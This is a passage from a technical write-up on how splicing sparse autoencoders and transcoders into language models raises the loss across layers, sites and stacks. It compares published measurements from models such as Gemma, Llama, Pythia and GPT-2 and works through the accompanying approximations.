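Later layers can compute something different from before even when the loss increases little. Among SAEs at layer 6 with similar loss increases, the end-to-end SAE caused much larger errors than the local SAE at every later layer. Its features also varied greatly between random seeds, so there are apparently many ways to reach the same predictions. The downstream SAE had a larger error than the local SAE at layer 6 but almost the same errors in later layers, so some of the extra error at layer 6 had no lasting effect. The pattern was the same at layers 2 and 10.

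### From the splice to the output

The KL divergence makes the role of depth easier to see. It has no linear term, since it reaches its minimum of zero when $e = 0$. For a small error at one position after layer $\ell$ of a model whose last layer is $N$, and leaving out effects on other positions,

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,(Je)^\top \left(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)(Je), \qquad J = U\,(I + A_{N}) \cdots (I + A_{\ell+1})$$

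where $p$ is the original distribution over next tokens. $A_k$ is the linear approximation of how block $k$'s contribution changes when its input changes, and $U$ does the same for the final normalization and the conversion into token scores. The matrix built from $p$ is the same at every depth, so depth matters only through $Je$, the error as it arrives at the output.

Each block that an error passes through can amplify it or cancel part of it. An early error passes through more blocks than a late one, so an early splice should increase the loss more than a late one if blocks mostly amplify errors, and less if they mostly cancel them.

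Work on pruning, which sets many of a model's weights to zero, supports amplification. *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (2025) proves that a larger error at one layer raises a lower bound on the error at the next, and concludes that early layers need more protection. The measured profiles for single splices show the reverse pattern. However, pruning adds new errors at every layer, while a single splice leaves all later layers intact. A growing error in the activations also need not mean a growing loss, as the end-to-end SAEs show.

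The measured rise fits absorption better. The downstream SAE's extra error vanishes, which shows that some errors do fade, but its training selected for this property. None of these studies shows that the errors of ordinary dictionaries fade in the same way.

### Does a longer residual stream raise the cost?

Residual vectors get longer with depth, so the same FVU means a larger absolute error at a late layer. Normalization cancels much of the effect on the loss, because every block rescales the residual stream to a standard length before using it. If multiplying the activation by $\alpha$ did not change the loss at all, the gradient would shrink by a factor of $\alpha$ and the curvature by $\alpha^2$, which would exactly offset the growth of the squared error. Length alone would then have no effect on how much a given FVU raises the loss.

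Shrinking the residual stream after the last block has almost no effect on the model's output, because only the final normalization, which cancels the change in scale, and the conversion into token scores remain. Shrinking it earlier does change the output, because later blocks add their outputs to the unnormalized stream, and those outputs carry more weight when the stream is smaller.

The end-to-end SAEs are good evidence for this account. Excluding the first position, their reconstructions had 67% of the original vectors' length at layer 2, 31% at layer 6 and 15% at layer 10. The L1 penalty is lower for small feature values, so training will shrink the output wherever this barely raises the loss. Length by itself evidently matters little late in the model. At layer 10, the error must have been at least 85% as long as the activation, yet the loss rose by only 0.131 nats. A local SAE at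 the same layer kept 91% of the length and raised the loss by 0.122 nats, with 163 active features to the end-to-end SAE's 62.

A growing residual stream could still make late errors raise the loss more than early ones, because early errors become smaller relative to the stream as it grows. Suppose an error is 30% as long as the stream at an early layer, and the stream triples in length by the end. If the blocks in between leave the error unchanged, it is only 10% of the final length, and by the quadratic formula it raises the loss a ninth as much as a 30% error at the end. This explanation fits the profiles in GPT-2 and Llama, but it is conjecture. One could test it by adding random errors of a fixed relative size at each depth, which would also remove the effect of any differences between the dictionaries.

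An error near the output also has fewer blocks left to dilute it, so the effects of closeness and dilution are hard to separate. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan spliced SAEs with 64 active features into the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B and measured losses of 3.252 nats at layer 3, 3.230 at layer 12 and 3.671 at layer 23. The clean loss is the same for all three, so splicing at layer 23 adds 0.44 nats more than splicing at layer 12. The loss is slightly higher at layer 3 than at layer 12, so it doesn't rise steadily with depth. Layer 23 is also the final block, whose activations behave differently, so its result can't be taken as a typical effect of depth.

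### A few huge activations can hide the error

A few tokens, often including the first in a text, produce residual vectors with extremely large entries. Early MLP layers write these massive activations, and later attention layers direct surplus attention to the tokens that carry them. These activations can account for most of a layer's variance. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan examined, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

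Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance, and call everything outside PC1 the content. FVU is then a weighted average:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

SAEs reproduce PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the content FVU is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported FVU. In Qwen-2.5-7B, dictionaries that explain 99.96% of the total variance leave 33% of the content variance unexplained.

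The distortion varies with depth because $w_1$, PC1's share of the variance, does. In Pythia-160M, PC1 accounts for 21% of the variance at layer 1, about 93% at layers 3 to 5 and 45% at layer 10. A dictionary that missed 20% of the content at every layer would have a total FVU of about 16% at layer 1, 1.3% at layer 4 and 11% at layer 10. Its FVU would be lowest in the middle layers only because PC1 adds so much to the total variance, which is the denominator of FVU.

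This weakens the comparison between layers 7 and 11 of GPT-2. Their dictionaries have almost equal FVUs but may miss different amounts of content if PC1's share differs between the layers. It also matters whether the evaluation counts the first token, because leaving it out cut PC1's share from 97% to 4% in Delisle and Tan's test on the middle of GPT-2. The comparison between layers of Llama is safer, since the published Llama dictionaries have content FVUs only 2% to 6% above their total FVUs at the three layers tested.

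The loss is far more sensitive to PC1 than to a random direction, at least for large changes. When Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 component with its average, the loss rose by 0.80 nats in GPT-2 and 5.9 in Qwen. Doing the same to a random direction added less than 0.01 nats in either model. In GPT-2, replacing the PC1 component with a separate average for each token position added only 0.004 nats. Together with the layer-10 experiment, this suggests that GPT-2 depends on the huge PC1 value at the first position and hardly at all on small variations elsewhere.

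A dictionary that reconstructs huge activations badly raises the loss a lot. Delisle and Tan trained a dictionary for GPT-2 after excluding all activations with more than ten times the median norm, then spliced it in on all tokens. The loss was 1.2 nats higher than with a standard dictionary, even though tokens with such large activations are rare.

Standard dictionaries avoid that failure, but on tokens with massive activations they use about 63 of their 64 active features on PC1. Delisle and Tan therefore removed PC1 before training and added its exact value back after reconstruction, a method they call bypass. In the middle layers of nine models, bypass cut the loss increase by 44% in Qwen and by 0.6% to 10.6% in the other eight, so massive activations explain a large part of the increase in Qwen and a small part elsewhere.

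Dominant directions don't explain the jump in loss at the end of Pythia-1.4B. The first principal component holds about 93% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at layer 23. Bypassing it lowers the loss by 0.011 nats at layer 3, 0.006 at layer 12 and 0.002 at layer 23, where the loss is highest.

### Are the middle layers richer?

Another proposal is that middle layers carry more information per token, so a dictionary with a fixed L0 has to leave more out. In the approximate formula, this would increase the loss by raising FVU, so it can be tested by comparing content FVU across layers. Delisle and Tan measured content FVU for several published suites on Wikipedia text. The rows below use the wider dictionaries, with similar L0 within each model.

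| Model | Layer | L0 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6 | 61 | 15.0% | 15.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 74 | 17.7% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 64 | 20.7% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 49 | 17.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 58 | 17.5% | 27.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35 | 51 | 22.1% | 23.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 35 | 33.4% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 35 | 31.8% | 32.5% |
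| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 | 32 | 36.0% | 38.0% |

Gemma 2 9B fits the proposal. Its early and middle layers look equally easy to reconstruct by total FVU, but the middle dictionary misses 50% more content than the early one, even though it has more active features. In Gemma 2 2B, the middle and late layers are about equally hard to reconstruct. In Llama, the middle layer is slightly easier than the others.

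The number of features needed to reach a given loss shows a similar rise up to the middle of the model. In *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, holding the loss increase to 10% of the clean loss took 62 active features at an early layer of Pythia-70M and 117 at a middle one. For Pythia-410M the figures were 107 and 188. These results come from one training run per setting, each on only 10 million tokens, and longer runs improved some of the dictionaries a lot. In GPT-2, the number keeps rising after the middle. The local SAE at layer 10 needed 163 features to bring the loss increase slightly below what 69 gave at layer 6. A layer may need more features because it holds more information or because the same error there does more harm, and these counts don't distinguish between the two explanations.

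In Llama, content FVU varies by less than a fifth across the three layers. That is far too little to explain why the loss increase triples, even allowing for the slightly different layers and text in the two sets of measurements. Most of the tripling must come from differences in how strongly the output responds to the errors, which nobody has yet measured layer by layer.

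## Do MLP, attention and residual-stream dictionaries cost different amounts?

Splicing a dictionary into the residual stream generally raises the loss more than splicing one into an MLP or attention output, even when the dictionaries reconstruct their activations about equally well. With dictionaries of 32,000 features in Llama-3.1-8B, the increase is roughly 0.001 to 0.01 nats at attention outputs, 0.02 to 0.2 at MLP outputs and 0.05 to 2 in the residual stream. This is probably because each MLP or attention output is only a small part of the residual stream, so an error in it disturbs later layers less. Figures in nats are scarce because several papers give only charts or the percentage of loss recovered.

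### Measurements in Gemma and Llama

Lieberum and colleagues compared the three sites in the middle of two models, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. At matched L0, the residual-stream dictionaries consistently raised the loss more than the MLP and attention dictionaries did, although FVU was roughly the same at all three sites. McDougall and colleagues reported the same pattern for Gemma 3 in 2025. Neither paper gives the loss increase in nats for each site.

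On Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, the page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* covers a residual-stream SAE with 16,384 features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Splicing in the SAE raises the loss from 2.94 to 3.05 nats, an increase of about 0.11.

The Llama dictionaries from He and colleagues cover every site in every layer. The ranges below are approximate because they come from chart axes.

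| What the dictionary replaces | Loss increase, 32,000 features (nats) | Loss increase, 128,000 features (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.001–0.01 | 0.002–0.01 |
| MLP output (SAE) | 0.02–0.2 | 0.02–0.2 |
| MLP layer (transcoder) | 0.02–0.3 | 0.02–0.2 |
| Residual stream after the block | 0.05–2 | 0.02–1 |

Each range covers all layers, so the table doesn't compare sites at the same depth. In the earlier single-layer results, even the best residual-stream dictionary at layer 15 raises the loss by about 16 times the largest increase in the attention range, and every one at layer 23 raises it more than an MLP SAE does at any layer. At layer 7, the residual-stream increases overlap with the MLP range, so the gap between those two sites may be small in early layers.

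He and colleagues write that the residual-stream dictionaries generally did better than the others on sparsity, explained variance and loss, but their charts contradict this for loss. They suggest that several layers may build a feature together, each contributing only a small part, which would make the feature harder to learn from any one layer's output. That could make the residual stream easier to reconstruct, but it doesn't make errors there less harmful.

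The length of the test passages may also affect the comparison. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error at the MLP output peaks at about the tenth token and then falls slightly. At the attention output, the error keeps rising, but very little after 100 tokens. In the residual stream, it levels off more slowly. Short passages would therefore make the residual-stream dictionary look slightly better in the comparison.

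The Gemma 3 suite would allow a much better comparison. It includes SAEs for all three sites, as well as transcoders, at every layer of five models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. These dictionaries have 16,000 or 256,000 features and a target L0 of 10 or 100. Running the splice test on them would give the missing figures in nats at the same layer, width and sparsity.

### Why a residual-stream splice does more harm

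Take an MLP layer whose output is $m$, and the residual stream immediately after it. Splicing at the MLP output adds an error $e_m$ to $m$. Splicing into the stream adds an error $e_r$ to the whole sum:

$$x_{\text{mid}} + (m + e_m) = x_{\text{out}} + e_m \qquad \text{or} \qquad x_{\text{out}} + e_r$$

After this point the two experiments are the same. In both, the later layers receive the original activation plus an error, so any difference in loss must come from the length or direction of that error.

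Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that the difference comes from the lengths of the vectors being reconstructed. A single layer usually contributes only a small fraction of the residual stream, so an error that is large relative to the layer's output is still small relative to the stream. The rest of the stream bypasses a splice at the layer's output, whereas a residual-stream splice replaces the whole stream.

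Suppose the stream has a length of 100, the MLP output has a length of 20, and both dictionaries have an FVU of 0.1. If the mean activation is negligible, the squared error is a tenth of the squared length, which gives

$$\|e_r\| \approx \sqrt{0.1} \times 100 \approx 32, \qquad \|e_m\| \approx \sqrt{0.1} \times 20 \approx 6$$

The error in the stream is five times as long. If the loss grows with the square of the error, and the later layers are equally sensitive to both errors, the residual-stream splice raises the loss $5^2 = 25$ times as much. Under the same assumptions, even deleting the MLP output altogether, which creates an error of length 20, would raise the loss only $20^2/(0.1 \times 100^2)$, or 40%, as much as the residual-stream splice.

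The example assumes that the means are negligible. The variance in FVU excludes them, so if the mean made up half of the stream's squared length and none of the MLP output's, the ratio would fall from 25 to 12.5.

The assumption of equal sensitivity, or equal curvature in the quadratic approximation for small errors, is harder to check. The gap would narrow if the next few layers depend heavily on this MLP's output and widen if they hardly use it. An error a third as long as the residual-stream vector may also be too large for the approximation to hold.

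In Llama, the gap between MLP and residual-stream dictionaries looks smaller than in the example. For the narrower dictionaries, the ends of the residual-stream range are about 2.5 and 10 times the ends of the MLP range, though they may come from different layers. The mean can't explain the smaller gap, because He and colleagues measure unexplained variance against the full squared length. Llama's MLP outputs may be more than a fifth as long as its residual stream, or the model may be more sensitive to errors in them. The MLP dictionaries also fit worse in places, leaving up to about half of the squared length unexplained, compared with about 40% in the residual stream.

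Each block adds its attention output to the residual stream before its MLP runs, so an error in that output can also change what the MLP computes. In Llama this evidently adds little to the loss, since attention dictionaries raise it least.

### Turning percentages into nats

*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024 conference version) reports results for dictionaries trained at all three sites in five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma-7B. A Gated SAE uses separate computations to determine whether a feature is active and to estimate its value. At nearly every site, Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss at a given L0 than the older design with an L1 penalty.

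The paper measures damage only as the percentage of loss recovered, but it also lists the model's loss after setting each activation to zero, so the percentages can be converted to increases in loss. The table shows how far each of these ablations raises the loss above its clean value of 2.54 nats for Gemma-7B and 1.97 for Pythia-2.8B.

| Model | Layer | Attention output set to zero (nats) | MLP output set to zero (nats) | Residual stream set to zero (nats) |
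|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6 | 0.187 | 0.234 | 13.6 |
| Gemma-7B | 13 | 0.014 | 0.045 | 27.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 20 | 0.030 | 0.146 | 17.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 27 | 0.539 | 23.6 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 4 | 0.066 | 0.076 | 11.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 12 | 0.043 | 0.047 | 8.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 16 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 9.7 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 20 | 0.057 | 0.132 | 8.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 28 | 0.006 | 0.045 | 25.9 |

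The loss a dictionary adds, in nats, is the share of loss it does not recover multiplied by the figure in the table. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a dictionary that recovers 90% of the loss adds 0.003 nats at the attention output, 0.015 at the MLP output and 1.7 in the residual stream. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that residual-stream dictionaries tended to recover a much higher percentage, as one would expect from these figures.

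The ablation figures also put an upper limit on the loss a reasonable MLP dictionary can add. If it does no worse than an output of zero, it adds at most 0.146 nats at layer 20 of Gemma-7B. A residual-stream dictionary at the same layer would have to recover 99.1% of the loss to add no more than that. The required percentage ranges from 98.3% to 99.8% across the table, excluding layer 27 of Gemma-7B. A residual-stream dictionary that recovered 98.2%, as OpenAI's did in GPT-4, would therefore add more loss at any of these eight layers than deleting the MLP output would.

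A dictionary can capture a layer poorly and still raise the loss only slightly. Deleting the attention output at layer 13 of Gemma-7B raises the loss by only 0.014 nats, so a splice that adds 0.007 has lost half of what the layer contributes to the predictions. The increase in nats measures the damage to the model, but the percentage is a better guide to how much of the layer's own effect survives. The attention dictionaries in Llama may look good at 0.001 to 0.01 nats because each attention layer matters little on its own. Settling this would require ablation losses, which He and colleagues don't report.

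Two details of the Gated SAE experiments also limit what they can show about sites. In Pythia-2.8B, the residual-stream dictionaries are only a quarter as wide as the others, because many features had died in early runs, and this puts the residual stream at a disadvantage unrelated to the site. The paper's third model, a one-layer transformer called GELU-1L, can't be used to compare sites because its dictionaries cover only the MLP's neurons, the values inside the MLP before its last matrix multiplication.

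### Layers that break the pattern

Deleting the MLP output of layer 27, the last block of Gemma-7B, raises the loss far more than deleting the whole residual stream there. With the stream deleted, the model has no input to predict from, so it gives every token the same probability. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the loss should be $\ln 256{,}000 \approx 12.45$ nats, which matches the measured value. Deleting only the MLP output gives a loss of 26.1 nats, so the rest of the stream must make the model confident in the wrong tokens.

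The bypass does not limit the added loss at this layer, because the rest of the stream is useless without the MLP's contribution. An MLP dictionary that recovered 99% of the loss here would still add 0.24 nats, which is more than deleting the entire MLP output adds at any other layer in the table.

At the same layer, some attention-output dictionaries recovered more than 100% of the loss, meaning the model predicted the text better with the splice than without it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced this to their text, which differed from Gemma's training data. Replacing the attention output with its average also lowered the loss on that text, so a dictionary with no active features, which always outputs the average, would score above 100% too.

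Setting that output to zero raises the loss by 0.54 nats. Evidently the model depends on the constant part of the output, while the part that varies from token to token slightly raises the loss on this text. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that the average is a better baseline than zero for calculating the percentage of loss recovered. At this site, though, using the average would make the denominator negative and the percentage meaningless.

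There are milder exceptions too. In Pythia-2.8B, deleting the MLP output at layer 20 raises the loss about three times as much as at layer 16 or layer 28. In Gemma-7B, deleting it at layer 6 raises the loss five times as much as at layer 13. These are ablations rather than splices, but they show that layers of the same kind can differ widely in importance, so a measurement at one MLP is a poor guide to another.

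Comparing sites at a single L0 can also mislead if the dictionary at one site is badly trained. At some sites in both models, the percentage of loss recovered did not rise steadily with L0, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues attributed to difficulties in training.

### What counts as a layer's output

The Gated SAE dictionaries, like those in Gemma Scope, are trained on the attention output from before the layer's last matrix multiplication. Both groups followed earlier 2024 work on attention dictionaries by Connor Kissane and colleagues. An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. Lieberum and colleagues join the outputs of all the heads into one vector and train a single dictionary on it. He and colleagues describe their site as the output of the attention layer, which suggests that they use the vector the layer adds to the residual stream.

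FVU depends on whether the site is taken before or after its last matrix, $W_O$. A dictionary error $e$ before the matrix becomes $W_O e$ after it, and the matrix may enlarge some directions and shrink others. Suppose the activation varies equally along two directions, and the matrix doubles the first and halves the second. A dictionary that reproduces the first direction perfectly and misses the second has an FVU of 50% before the matrix. After it, the variances are 4 and 0.25, so FVU is $0.25/4.25$, or about 6%. If the dictionary misses the first direction instead, FVU is still 50% before the matrix but 94% after it. FVU from the two versions of the site therefore isn't comparable.

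The loss increase avoids this problem because it measures how the splice affects the model's predictions. It still depends on where the dictionary was trained, since training before the matrix gives equal weight to directions the matrix will enlarge and directions it will shrink.

The layer's final normalization also matters, because Gemma Scope's attention dictionaries come before it and its MLP dictionaries come after it. If an attention dictionary returned a vector with the right direction but only 90% of the right length, the normalization would restore the length and the loss wouldn't change. The same error at the MLP output would be added to the residual stream uncorrected. FVU would be about 1% in both cases, if the mean activation is negligible.

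This correction would matter most for dictionaries with an L1 penalty, which shrinks feature values, and less for Gemma Scope's, which use an L0 penalty. Even so, the position of the normalization could explain part of the difference between Gemma Scope's attention and MLP results.

### An MLP SAE or a transcoder?

An SAE at an MLP output and a transcoder for the same layer write to the same place in the residual stream, so the bypass protects the model equally from errors in either one. But the transcoder has to imitate the MLP, while the SAE only has to compress its output.

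In Gemma 2 2B, Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders raised the loss more than MLP SAEs at the same L0, in layers throughout the model. They trained both in almost the same way, but for the transcoders they set the encoder's starting weights differently and did not subtract the decoder's constant term from the input. The SAE's starting weights and the subtraction make sense only when a dictionary reconstructs its own input.

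*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* had found the opposite in GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Transcoders may work less well on larger models or on Gemma's more complex MLPs, and JumpReLU may help SAEs more than it helps transcoders. The GPT-2 work also used a low learning rate and none of the newer methods for preventing dead features. Lieberum and colleagues also say that either group's code may have a bug.

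In principle, the SAE has an easier task than the transcoder because its input is the output it has to reconstruct. Suppose an SAE had the same decoder as a given transcoder, and a perfect encoder. For each token, it could use the same features with the same values, or a better combination if there is one, so it would never do worse at reconstruction.

Real encoders are imperfect because they make only one linear pass followed by a threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping the decoders of trained SAEs and replacing the encoders with an iterative search for the best sparse code. The gap between the encoder and the search was much smaller for Gated SAEs than for the older design. If the right features are easier to read from the MLP's input than from its output, a transcoder could therefore beat an older SAE but lose that advantage as SAE encoders improve.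 This would fit the reversal between GPT-2 and Gemma, though none of these experiments tests it directly.

The difference between transcoders and MLP SAEs looks small in Llama. With 32,000 features, loss increases by up to about 0.3 nats for transcoders and 0.2 for MLP SAEs, and with 128,000 features the two ranges are about the same. A small extra loss may be acceptable because transcoders make circuits easier to trace.

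Skip transcoders might narrow the gap further. McDougall and colleagues found that adding the linear term lowered FVU at a given L0 in Gemma 3. They don't compare the loss increase with that of MLP SAEs, so it is unclear whether the newest transcoders still increase the loss more.

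## What happens to the loss when several dictionaries are spliced in at once?

Splicing several dictionaries into a model at once generally raises the loss more than splicing in one, but the total increase need not equal the sum of the separate increases. In Gemma 2 9B, stacks of four to seven ordinary SAEs in the residual stream raise the loss by 1.6 to 2.4 nats, which multiplies perplexity by 5 to 11. Four SAEs in Pythia-1.4B raise the loss by less than the sum of their separate increases, while seven in Llama-3.1-8B probably raise it by more.

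Joseph Bloom's post on GPT-2 small reports loss increases of up to about 0.3 nats from splicing in one SAE at a time. In a 2024 comment, a reader asked about splicing in several at once and expected the errors to add up, perhaps worse than linearly, unless every SAE missed roughly the same part of the activation. Bloom had not tried this, though he had once or twice seen errors from an early splice carry on into later layers. His twelve increases sum to 1.67 nats, give or take 0.6 because the clean loss was rounded, but that sum is only a guess at the increase from splicing in all twelve together.

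### What "compounding" can mean

Researchers often say that errors compound, which can mean three things. It can mean that the total loss grows as they add dictionaries, that it grows by more than the sum of the increases each dictionary causes alone, or that later layers of the model amplify the error from a splice, which can happen with only one dictionary.

*SAE regularization produces more interpretable models* (Lai and Heimersheim, 2024) used "compound cross-entropy loss increase" for the increase in loss with an SAE at every layer. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen et al., 2025) borrowed the term for the total loss, without subtracting the model's loss without SAEs. Both are totals for all the SAEs together, so neither shows whether the combined increase equals the sum of the increases from inserting each SAE alone.

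Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, introduced a measure that does. Let $CE(S)$ be the model's loss with dictionaries spliced in at a set of layers $S$, and $CE(\emptyset)$ the clean loss. Then

$$\Delta_S = CE(S) - CE(\emptyset), \qquad OI(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} \Delta_{\{\ell\}}$$

They call $OI$ the overinteraction. Suppose one dictionary raises the loss by 0.10 nats on its own and another raises it by 0.20. The overinteraction is +0.15 if the two together raise the loss by 0.45, zero if they raise it by 0.30, and −0.08 if they raise it by 0.22. Even in the last case, the two together raise the loss more than either does alone.

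### Two ways to run a stack

In teacher-forced replacement, the experimenter runs the unmodified model and saves its activations. Each dictionary reconstructs the clean activation from its own layer, and the experimenter then splices the reconstructions into a second run. The name comes from the training of models that generate sequences, where each step receives the correct previous item instead of the model's own prediction.

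Online replacement uses only one run, in which each dictionary takes as input the activation at its layer, including the effects of every earlier splice. The two procedures give the same result for a single dictionary and start to differ when a second is added.

Only the online loss shows how well a model would work if dictionaries permanently replaced its layers, because that model would have no clean run to supply inputs. Teacher forcing helps diagnose where the loss comes from. If a stack of dictionaries does well on clean inputs but badly online, the reconstructions are good enough on familiar activations, and the extra loss comes from earlier splices changing the inputs to later ones.

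### How errors build up from layer to layer

A short calculation shows what can happen in an online stack. Let $x_\ell$ be the clean residual stream at splice $\ell$, and $e_\ell$ the error in the stream just after that splice. Let $F_\ell$ be everything the model computes between this splice and the next. Without any dictionaries, $x_{\ell+1} = F_\ell(x_\ell)$. With an error that is small enough for a linear approximation,

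$$F_\ell(x_\ell + e_\ell) \approx F_\ell(x_\ell) + J_\ell\, e_\ell$$

where the matrix $J_\ell$ describes how small changes at one splice alter the stream at the next. The dictionary there adds an error of its own, $\delta_{\ell+1}$, so

$$e_{\ell+1} \approx J_\ell\, e_\ell + \delta_{\ell+1}$$

Applying this again and again gives the error after the last splice $L$ as a sum with one term per dictionary:

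$$e_L \approx \sum_{k=1}^{L} J_{L-1} \cdots J_k\, \delta_k$$

The total error after the last dictionary is a sum with one term for each dictionary. The last dictionary's error enters the sum unchanged, while each earlier dictionary's error has first passed through the layers between that dictionary and the last one. The squared length of the sum equals the squared lengths of the terms added together, plus cross terms that depend on the angles between them. If the errors are independent and average to zero, the cross terms also average to zero.

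Take a model with 26 layers, such as Gemma 2 2B, and suppose each dictionary adds an error with a squared length of 0.01, in units where the final stream has a squared length of 1. If the layers leave errors unchanged, 26 independent errors add up to $26 \times 0.01 = 0.26$. If every layer stretches errors by 5%, it multiplies their squared length by $1.05^2 = 1.1025$, and the total is

$$0.01 \times \frac{1.1025^{26} - 1}{1.1025 - 1} \approx 1.14$$

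The error is then slightly longer than the stream. The table also includes the case where layers shrink errors, and the extreme case where all 26 errors arrive pointing in the same direction.

| Effect of each layer on existing errors | Final squared error, independent errors | Final squared error, all in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks their length by 5% | 0.10 | 2.2 |
| Leaves them unchanged | 0.26 | 6.8 |
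| Stretches their length by 5% | 1.14 | 26 |

The angles between the errors matter more here than the stretching, but stretching also changes which dictionaries contribute most to the final error. If the errors are independent and grow by 5% per layer, the first seven of the 26 dictionaries account for just over half of the final squared error. If they shrank by 5% per layer instead, the last few would account for most of it.

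The actual stretching in language models is hard to estimate, and random noise is a poor substitute for a dictionary's errors. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, recount experiments by Wes Gurnee in which SAE errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same length. The difference disappeared when other researchers later compared SAE errors with changes that pointed from one real activation towards another. A measurement of $J_\ell$ should therefore use the dictionaries' own errors, or at least directions that occur in real activations.

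### Amplified errors can still be additive

If later layers amplify errors, they also do so when an experimenter splices in only one early dictionary, so the loss increase measured for that dictionary already includes the amplification. Amplification therefore doesn't imply that a stack of dictionaries raises the loss by more than the sum of their separate increases.

The quadratic approximation for small errors makes this precise. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the errors from two dictionaries as they arrive at some common point late in the model, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss there. If we ignore the linear terms, the separate increases are $\tfrac12 e_1^\top H e_1$ and $\tfrac12 e_2^\top H e_2$, and the increase for the pair is

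$$\tfrac12 (e_1+e_2)^\top H (e_1+e_2) = \tfrac12 e_1^\top H e_1 + \tfrac12 e_2^\top H e_2 + e_1^\top H e_2$$

The overinteraction is the last term, the cross term. Amplification makes all three terms larger, but a cross term of zero stays zero. Suppose each error alone raises the loss by 0.1 nats. If the errors are identical when they arrive, the pair raises the loss by 0.4 nats and the overinteraction is +0.2. If they are unrelated, the pair raises the loss by 0.2 nats and the overinteraction is zero. If they are exact opposites, they cancel and the overinteraction is −0.2.

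The argument assumes that the errors are small, which real ones often aren't. It also assumes that each dictionary makes the same error in the stack as it does alone, but its error will generally change because earlier dictionaries alter the activations it receives.

### Later encoders read unfamiliar activations

Researchers usually train a dictionary on activations from the unmodified model. In an online stack, every dictionary after the first receives activations that earlier splices have changed, and its encoder can respond disproportionately to a small change. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1.0 and a value of 1.1 on the clean activation. If an earlier splice lowers that value by 0.15, it falls below the threshold and the feature contributes nothing. In a TopK dictionary, a small change can push one feature out of the top $k$ and let an unrelated one in.

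An SAE in the residual stream may also remove part of an incoming error, because it outputs only combinations of its own directions and can leave out an error that matches none of them. In the recurrence, $\delta_{\ell+1}$ would then cancel part of $J_\ell e_\ell$. A dictionary at an MLP or attention output can't remove earlier errors from the stream this way, because the stream carries them past it.

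Training the dictionaries on altered inputs might help, but it makes training less stable. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes training one SAE at the input of an MLP and another at its output. At first, the MLP ran on the first SAE's reconstruction, so the second SAE's training data changed whenever the first SAE did, and early on the data contained nothing meaningful to learn. The researchers then ran the MLP on its real input. They also considered this more faithful to the model, because both SAEs then learned from unmodified activations. However, neither SAE was trained on the kind of input it would get in an online stack.

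A dictionary that does little damage when spliced in alone may do more when others are spliced in too. For example, the end-to-end SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained distort the activations that an ordinary SAE later in the model would take as input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness of end-to-end methods in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. These methods were less robust than the paper's own method, which splits up the model's weights instead of its activations, when the evaluation procedure differed from the one used in training.

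### A teacher-forced residual stack tests only its last dictionary

Under teacher forcing, a splice into the residual stream at every token position erases the effects of earlier dictionaries, so the loss doesn't reflect them. Later layers have no other copy of the stream, and when they attend to earlier positions, they read the overwritten stream there too.

Suppose ordinary SAEs at layers 5, 10 and 15 raise the loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 nats when each is spliced in alone. In a teacher-forced stack, the SAE at layer 15 receives the clean activation and overwrites the residual stream with the same reconstruction as when it was alone. The stack therefore raises the loss by exactly 0.3 nats, and would do so even if the SAEs at layers 5 and 10 produced random numbers. The overinteraction is −0.3 nats, which is the negative of the combined increases from layers 5 and 10.

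In online runs, the earlier dictionaries affect the loss because the SAE at layer 15 takes as input an activation that depends on their reconstructions. They can also affect it in teacher-forced runs if the experimenter leaves some token positions untouched, since errors can survive at those positions and spread again through attention.

Stacks at MLP or attention outputs behave differently because each layer's output is only one term in the sum that makes up the residual stream. If teacher-forced dictionaries replace all the MLP outputs, each adds an error to its own term that no later splice removes, and the attention layers respond to the altered stream. If teacher-forced dictionaries also replace all the attention outputs, no layer responds to the errors, and the error in the final residual stream is exactly their sum. The teacher-forced loss therefore reflects the errors of every dictionary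 in an MLP or attention stack, but of only one in an ordinary residual-stream stack.

### Training each dictionary on what is new

Poduval and colleagues tried to make residual-stream stacks work better by changing what the dictionaries learn. Most of the stream at a given layer comes from earlier layers, so separately trained SAEs use many of their features to represent the same information. In residualized SAEs (ReSAEs), each dictionary learns only the part of the activation that the previous dictionary's layer doesn't predict.

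The method works on a chosen set of layers, numbered here $m = 1, 2, \dots$ from early to late:

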